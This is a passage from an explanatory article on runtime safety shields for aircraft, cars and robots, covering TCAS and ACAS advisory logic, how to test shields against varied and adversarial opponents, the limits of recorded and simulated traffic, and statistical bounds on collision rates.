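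### What changed afterwards

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization later wrote this priority into its pilot procedures. The rule makes the assumption more likely to hold without changing the software. In 2004 the BFU also recommended work on sending advisories automatically to controllers, who would then know not to contradict them.

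TCAS version 7.1 also introduced logic that monitors whether aircraft comply with their advisories and allows reversals when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically, according to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009). This logic addresses what engineers call a vertical chase, in which both aircraft move in the same direction at nearly the same altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that a vertical chase can also happen when an aircraft without TCAS moves in a way that defeats the other's advisory.

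The new logic makes reversals easier, which could cause harm in ordinary encounters where both pilots comply. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes an evaluation that tested for this harm and also covered encounters in which one pilot ignored the advisory. It used more than eight million simulated encounters derived from aircraft tracks recorded in the United States.

Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old wording by manoeuvring in the wrong direction, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012). The assumption failed for these pilots because the instruction was unclear, and a better monitor would have detected the mistake only after they made it.

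### Planning for pilots who may not comply

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, includes uncertainty about pilots' responses in the calculation from the start. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) still described the versions for large aircraft as forthcoming. Its designers specify the probabilities of different aircraft movements and pilot responses, along with costs for collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. A computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected cost by the same backward calculation as for probabilistic shields, with costs in place of risks:

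Jₖ(s, a) = c(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advice a in state s, and Jₖ₋₁ is the expected cost over the remaining k − 1 steps. A computer does these calculations in advance and stores the results in tables, which the aircraft uses in flight.

A fixed response time describes real crews poorly. The Boeing's pilot reacted within two seconds and the BFU judged his response correct, but the aircraft took about 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Suppose instead that, in a model, a pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but 40 percent of pilots have not started responding after five seconds and 16 percent have not after ten. Advice based on this model has to work reasonably well for slow pilots too.

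The same kind of calculation can decide when to reverse. Suppose the chance of a collision depends on the advice and the other crew's actions as follows.

| Advice to own crew | Other crew complies | Other crew does the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original direction | 0.1% | 30% |
| Reverse | 5% | 2% |

Reversing the advice is safer once the chance that the other crew is doing the opposite of what the system assumes exceeds about 15 percent. A few seconds of movement in the wrong direction could raise the estimated chance above that level, whatever the current difference in altitude, so the system would not need proof that the assumption had failed before changing its advice.

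This makes the late-fallback problem less severe, because the advice accounts for unlikely responses before they occur. But advice with a low expected cost can still lead to a state from which a rare response causes a collision. The result also depends on which responses the model includes. If the model allows for slow pilots but not for pilots who do the opposite of what they are advised, it still leaves out a crew like the Tupolev's.

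## Testing caution and failure together

The first TCAS advisories at Überlingen would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed them, so a test with only obedient pilots would have missed the problem. Counting only collisions can also mislead, because a robot that never leaves its dock would pass the test. An evaluation of a shield needs to include other agents that behave in different ways, and to measure both collisions and lost performance in the same runs.

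### A panel of opponents

| Opponent | Example in the warehouse | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfies the assumption | Drivers who always obey the aisle rule | Faults in the shield, and needless caution |
| Noisy | Drivers who obey but brake late or steer unevenly | Whether small errors use up the safety margin |
| Outside the model | A driver on her phone who holds her speed and steering | What a broken assumption costs |
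| Trained to cause failure | A simulated driver rewarded for hitting the robot | Weaknesses that ordinary driving rarely exposes |
| Still learning | A rival robot that keeps training during the test | Whether the assumption goes out of date |

A tester can restrict the trained opponent to the assumed behaviour set to search for errors in the shield, or remove that restriction to find out how far an agent has to depart from the set to cause a crash. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) builds its shield around an adversary that is penalised for every disturbance, so it learns to cause a collision with as little disturbance as possible.

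A test should repeat the same scenes with different opponents. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes such a test for driving software. The software drives first in ordinary simulated traffic, then with up to two other cars acting as adversaries.

The number of agents also matters. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), policies that learned from a shield and then ran without it had no collisions when there were three agents, the number used in training. With 16 agents, they collided in 2 to 13 percent of episodes.

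A designer who knows every opponent in the panel can tune the shield to them, so the tester should withhold some. In one study, So and colleagues did this with a four-legged robot that had to avoid a small drone. The drone kept a constant speed and heading in training but turned towards the robot at random in the test. Their shield had the highest safety rate of those they compared.

### Measuring caution

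Five measures cover most of what a tester needs:

- The collision rate is the share of runs with at least one collision.
- The override rate is the share of time steps with an override.
- The lost reward or time is the difference from a run of the same scene with a hindsight shield, which has information about what the other agents will actually do.
- The size of the forbidden region is the share of states in which the shield would intervene, ideally weighted by how often they occur.
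- The violation rate is the share of runs in which another agent leaves the assumed behaviour set.

The override rate depends on the shielded agent as well as the shield. Heck and colleagues therefore tested their shields with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. Even a shield that forbids many actions may rarely override the timid agent.

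A shield can also have a low failure rate because it leaves tasks unfinished. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports both failures and unfinished runs, in tests without other agents. With one controller, a shield cut failures from 44 to 15 percent, but safe successes rose only from 52 to 57 percent. Most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs, which rose from 4 to 28 percent.

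*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods in a game between two four-legged robots. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. One method trained its policy with a shield. The other eight used four policies trained without one, each tested both without a shield and with the same shield added afterwards. Each method played 31,200 simulated games, including games against reckless opponents without shields.

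In the version with an attacker and a defender, the policy trained with the shield won 77.5 percent of its games and avoided safety violations in 87.9 percent. The best policy trained without the shield won 68.1 percent when it ran without one. Adding the shield reduced this to 46.0 percent and left the share of safe games at about 69 percent. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the shield keep proposing unsafe actions, which the shield then overrides. A tester should therefore test the shield with the agent that will run with it.

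Average results can also hide a weakness against one opponent. In a symmetric version of the game, the strongest opponent in the pool had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate against the policy trained with the shield, compared with 54 to 75 points higher against the other methods. None of these opponents had trained to beat the policy it faced, so one that had might do better.

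### Sorting the collisions

After each collision, the tester checks whether every other agent had stayed within the assumed behaviour set. If they had, and the run began in the safe set, a worst-case guarantee rules out the collision, so something must be wrong with the proof, the model or the implementation. For example, a formula may contain an error, the brakes may be weaker than the model assumes, or the code may respond late. One such collision refutes the guarantee. If the guarantee is probabilistic, the tester compares the collision rate with the permitted rate instead.

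The shield in the robot game was meant to protect against a worst-case opponent, but about one in ten symmetric games still included a safety violation. The opponents were the same kind of simulated robots the shield had trained against, so the likely cause is that the learned shield only approximates the perfect one in the theory.

Monitors like those of Strauss and Mitsch let the designer take a counterexample from simulation back to the formal model and correct the error there.

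A collision after an agent has left the set does not contradict the proof. It helps to measure what the assumption costs:

risk per encounter = chance of a violation × chance of a collision after a violation

Suppose an opponent leaves the assumed set in 40 of 1,000 runs, and 6 of those 40 runs end in a collision. One of the other 960 runs also ends in a collision, which the designer has to investigate as a fault. The estimated chance of a collision after a violation is 15 percent. If real drivers violate the assumption in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the estimated risk from violations is 1.5 collisions per 100,000 encounters. The raw collision rate of 0.7 percent is a poor estimate of the risk in real traffic, because the panel deliberately includes far more violations.

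### Plotting collisions against lost performance

The tester can see the trade-off by running the same panel with a series of assumed behaviour sets, each containing the one before. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s. The gaps come from the safe-distance formula, and the traffic flow is calculated for cars 5 m long. The collision counts are invented for illustration.

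| Hardest braking assumed | Gap | Cars per lane per hour | Collisions in 1,000 hard-braking incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 20.3 m | 4,260 | 210 |
| 7 m/s² | 31.0 m | 3,000 | 64 |
| 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | 2,450 | 15 |
| 9 m/s² | 45.3 m | 2,150 | 3 |
| 10 m/s² | 50.3 m | 1,950 | 0 |

The curve of collisions against lost traffic flow falls steeply and then flattens. Raising the limit from 6 to 7 m/s² prevents about 12 collisions for every 100 cars per hour lost, while raising it from 9 to 10 prevents about 1.5. Each opponent needs its own curve, because raising the limit above 6 m/s² only reduces traffic flow when the other drivers never brake harder than that.

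So and colleagues drew such curves for a robot crossing a 12 m stretch among five faster agents that an adversary could briefly push towards the robot. They tested each shield at 20 safety margins and two settings for how abruptly it intervened, with 200 runs per combination, or 8,000 runs per shield. They also varied the maximum disturbance that a worst-case shield assumed. Low maximums gave too little protection, and high ones kept the robot from making progress.

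Their own shield limits the total disturbance over time, so it can allow for a short, violent swerve without assuming the swerve will continue. At its best settings, it offered a better combination of safety and completed crossings than any of the others. The proof covers the exact value function, but the tests used a learned approximation.

Comparing shields at a single setting can be misleading. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that several rules for protecting a robot arm differed markedly at small fixed margins but had similar results when each was tested over its own range of margins. The arm's behavior after an override mattered more, and retreating preserved much more task success than holding still.

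### Why recordings mislead

Replaying recorded traffic takes few resources and is repeatable, but the recorded agents cannot react. If the shield brakes, the driver behind may run into the car because the car had not braked in the recording, and if the car signals to merge, nobody makes room.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which an automated car departs from the recording by turning, changing its lane position or driving at a different speed. The replayed agents collided with the car in 83 percent of these scenarios. The researchers had chosen scenarios that required a reaction, so the figure would be lower in ordinary traffic. But a shield matters most in conflicts like these, and every override makes the car depart from the recording.

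The scoring can add to the problem. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) found that some measures penalize software for driving differently from the human driver in the recording, no matter how well the software drives.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defends replay for testing because reactive agents make it hard to separate the software's errors from the simulator's. This is a good reason to use replay for repeatable checks of the code. Recordings can also show how often drivers exceeded an assumed limit and when the shield would first have intervened. Testing what happens after that first intervention requires reactive agents.

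### Simulated road users and real people

The simplest reactive agents follow a rule. In nuPlan, a widely used benchmark based on about 1,300 hours of driving, the standard simulated drivers follow the car ahead and ignore cars in neighbouring lanes. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced them with SMART, a model that learned to drive from recordings, and tested 14 planners. Nearly all the planners scored lower overall, although many did better in lane changes and turns. In the hardest scenarios, planners that had learned to drive suddenly got worse, while rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic behaviour.

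The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores the realism of simulated traffic from 0 to 1. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the score reflects how probable the recorded speeds, distances and positions are under the simulator. Cars that simply keep their velocity score 0.40, as *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives 0.65 for a rule-based simulator. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored 0.755 but had a worse collision rate than simulated drivers that scored 0.725. (These scores come from different editions of the challenge, so small differences between papers mean little.)

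A realistic simulator may still react badly to a car it does not control. The challenge lets the simulator move every vehicle, including the automated car, so it can coordinate them. Zhang and colleagues compared this setup with letting the automated car move independently. The table gives the average number of agents per scenario that caused a collision with the automated car.

| Simulated traffic | Simulator controls every car | Automated car moves independently |
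| --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed recording | – | 0.98 |
| CTG | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| VBD | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| SMART | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| TrajTok | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Even the best models caused about one collision for every seven of these scenarios. Attentive people would probably have avoided many of those collisions, since the researchers had selected conflicts that reasonable driving could resolve. A tester using such a simulator cannot tell a shield with a 1 percent collision rate from one with a 2 percent rate unless someone checks which collisions the simulator caused.

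Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a simulator validated with one driving policy may be wrong for another. A new policy might occasionally do something that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their confusion. Adding a shield also changes the policy, so a simulator validated without the shield may be wrong with it.

Tests with people avoid this problem, and in Inala and colleagues' study with 18 participants, they revealed failures that simulation had missed. But people adapt to the machine they face. When Wu and colleagues tested their robots against a human opponent, the human's peak acceleration averaged 5.8 m/s² against the best attacking robot and 1.0 m/s² against one of the weakest, so the stronger robot had the harder test. Wu and colleagues also ran only ten trials per role, and one defending robot stayed safe in all ten but never stopped the attacker.

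### What runs without a collision show

If each run has a chance p of ending in a collision, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Runs without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
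| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Tian and colleagues' collision-free roundabout tests had 20 interactions each, so they are compatible with a collision rate of almost 14 percent. With 100 runs, the upper bound on the collision rate is 3.0 percent if there are no collisions and 4.7 percent if there is one.

The bound applies only to the mix of opponents in the test. If a shield has no collisions in 20 runs against each of five opponents, the bound is 3 percent for an equal mix but 14 percent for each opponent separately. Repeating a deterministic simulation adds no evidence. Runs against a learning opponent are not independent, so the tester should freeze the opponent's policy at intervals and run a separate batch against each frozen version.

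This method is impractical for confirming very low failure rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. They calculate that showing this would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, which Roohi and colleagues equate to 1,000 people driving day and night for 114 years. Showing it with 95 percent confidence would take three times as many hours, all without a fatal accident. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

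Kalra and Paddock similarly conclude in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate in the United States.

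### What a proof adds

A proof covers every behaviour in the assumed set, including combinations that no test produced. It stays valid when the planner changes, provided the shield and the vehicle stay the same. The tester still has to measure whether the vehicle and its sensors match the model, how often other agents behave outside the assumed set, what happens when they do, and how much the shield reduces performance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on their proof for planning and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data can validate the sensing, if the car has redundant sensors.

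Measuring how often violations occur separately from how often they lead to collisions can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose 30,000 hours of recordings contain no violation, and 3,000 simulated violations lead to no collision. The upper bounds are about 1 violation in 10,000 hours and 1 collision in 1,000 violations. Together they limit the risk from violations to 1 collision in 10 million hours, with at least 90 percent confidence. Showing this by driving alone would take about 23 million hours without a collision.

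This calculation assumes that the simulated violations resemble real ones and that the recorded drivers behave like those the car will meet. The saving also shrinks if violations usually cause crashes. In the car-following example, a car ahead that braked just 1 m/s² harder than the assumed limit caused a serious collision, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from how rarely drivers brake harder than that limit. A new planner could raise that rate by provoking more hard braking, even though the proof would still hold.
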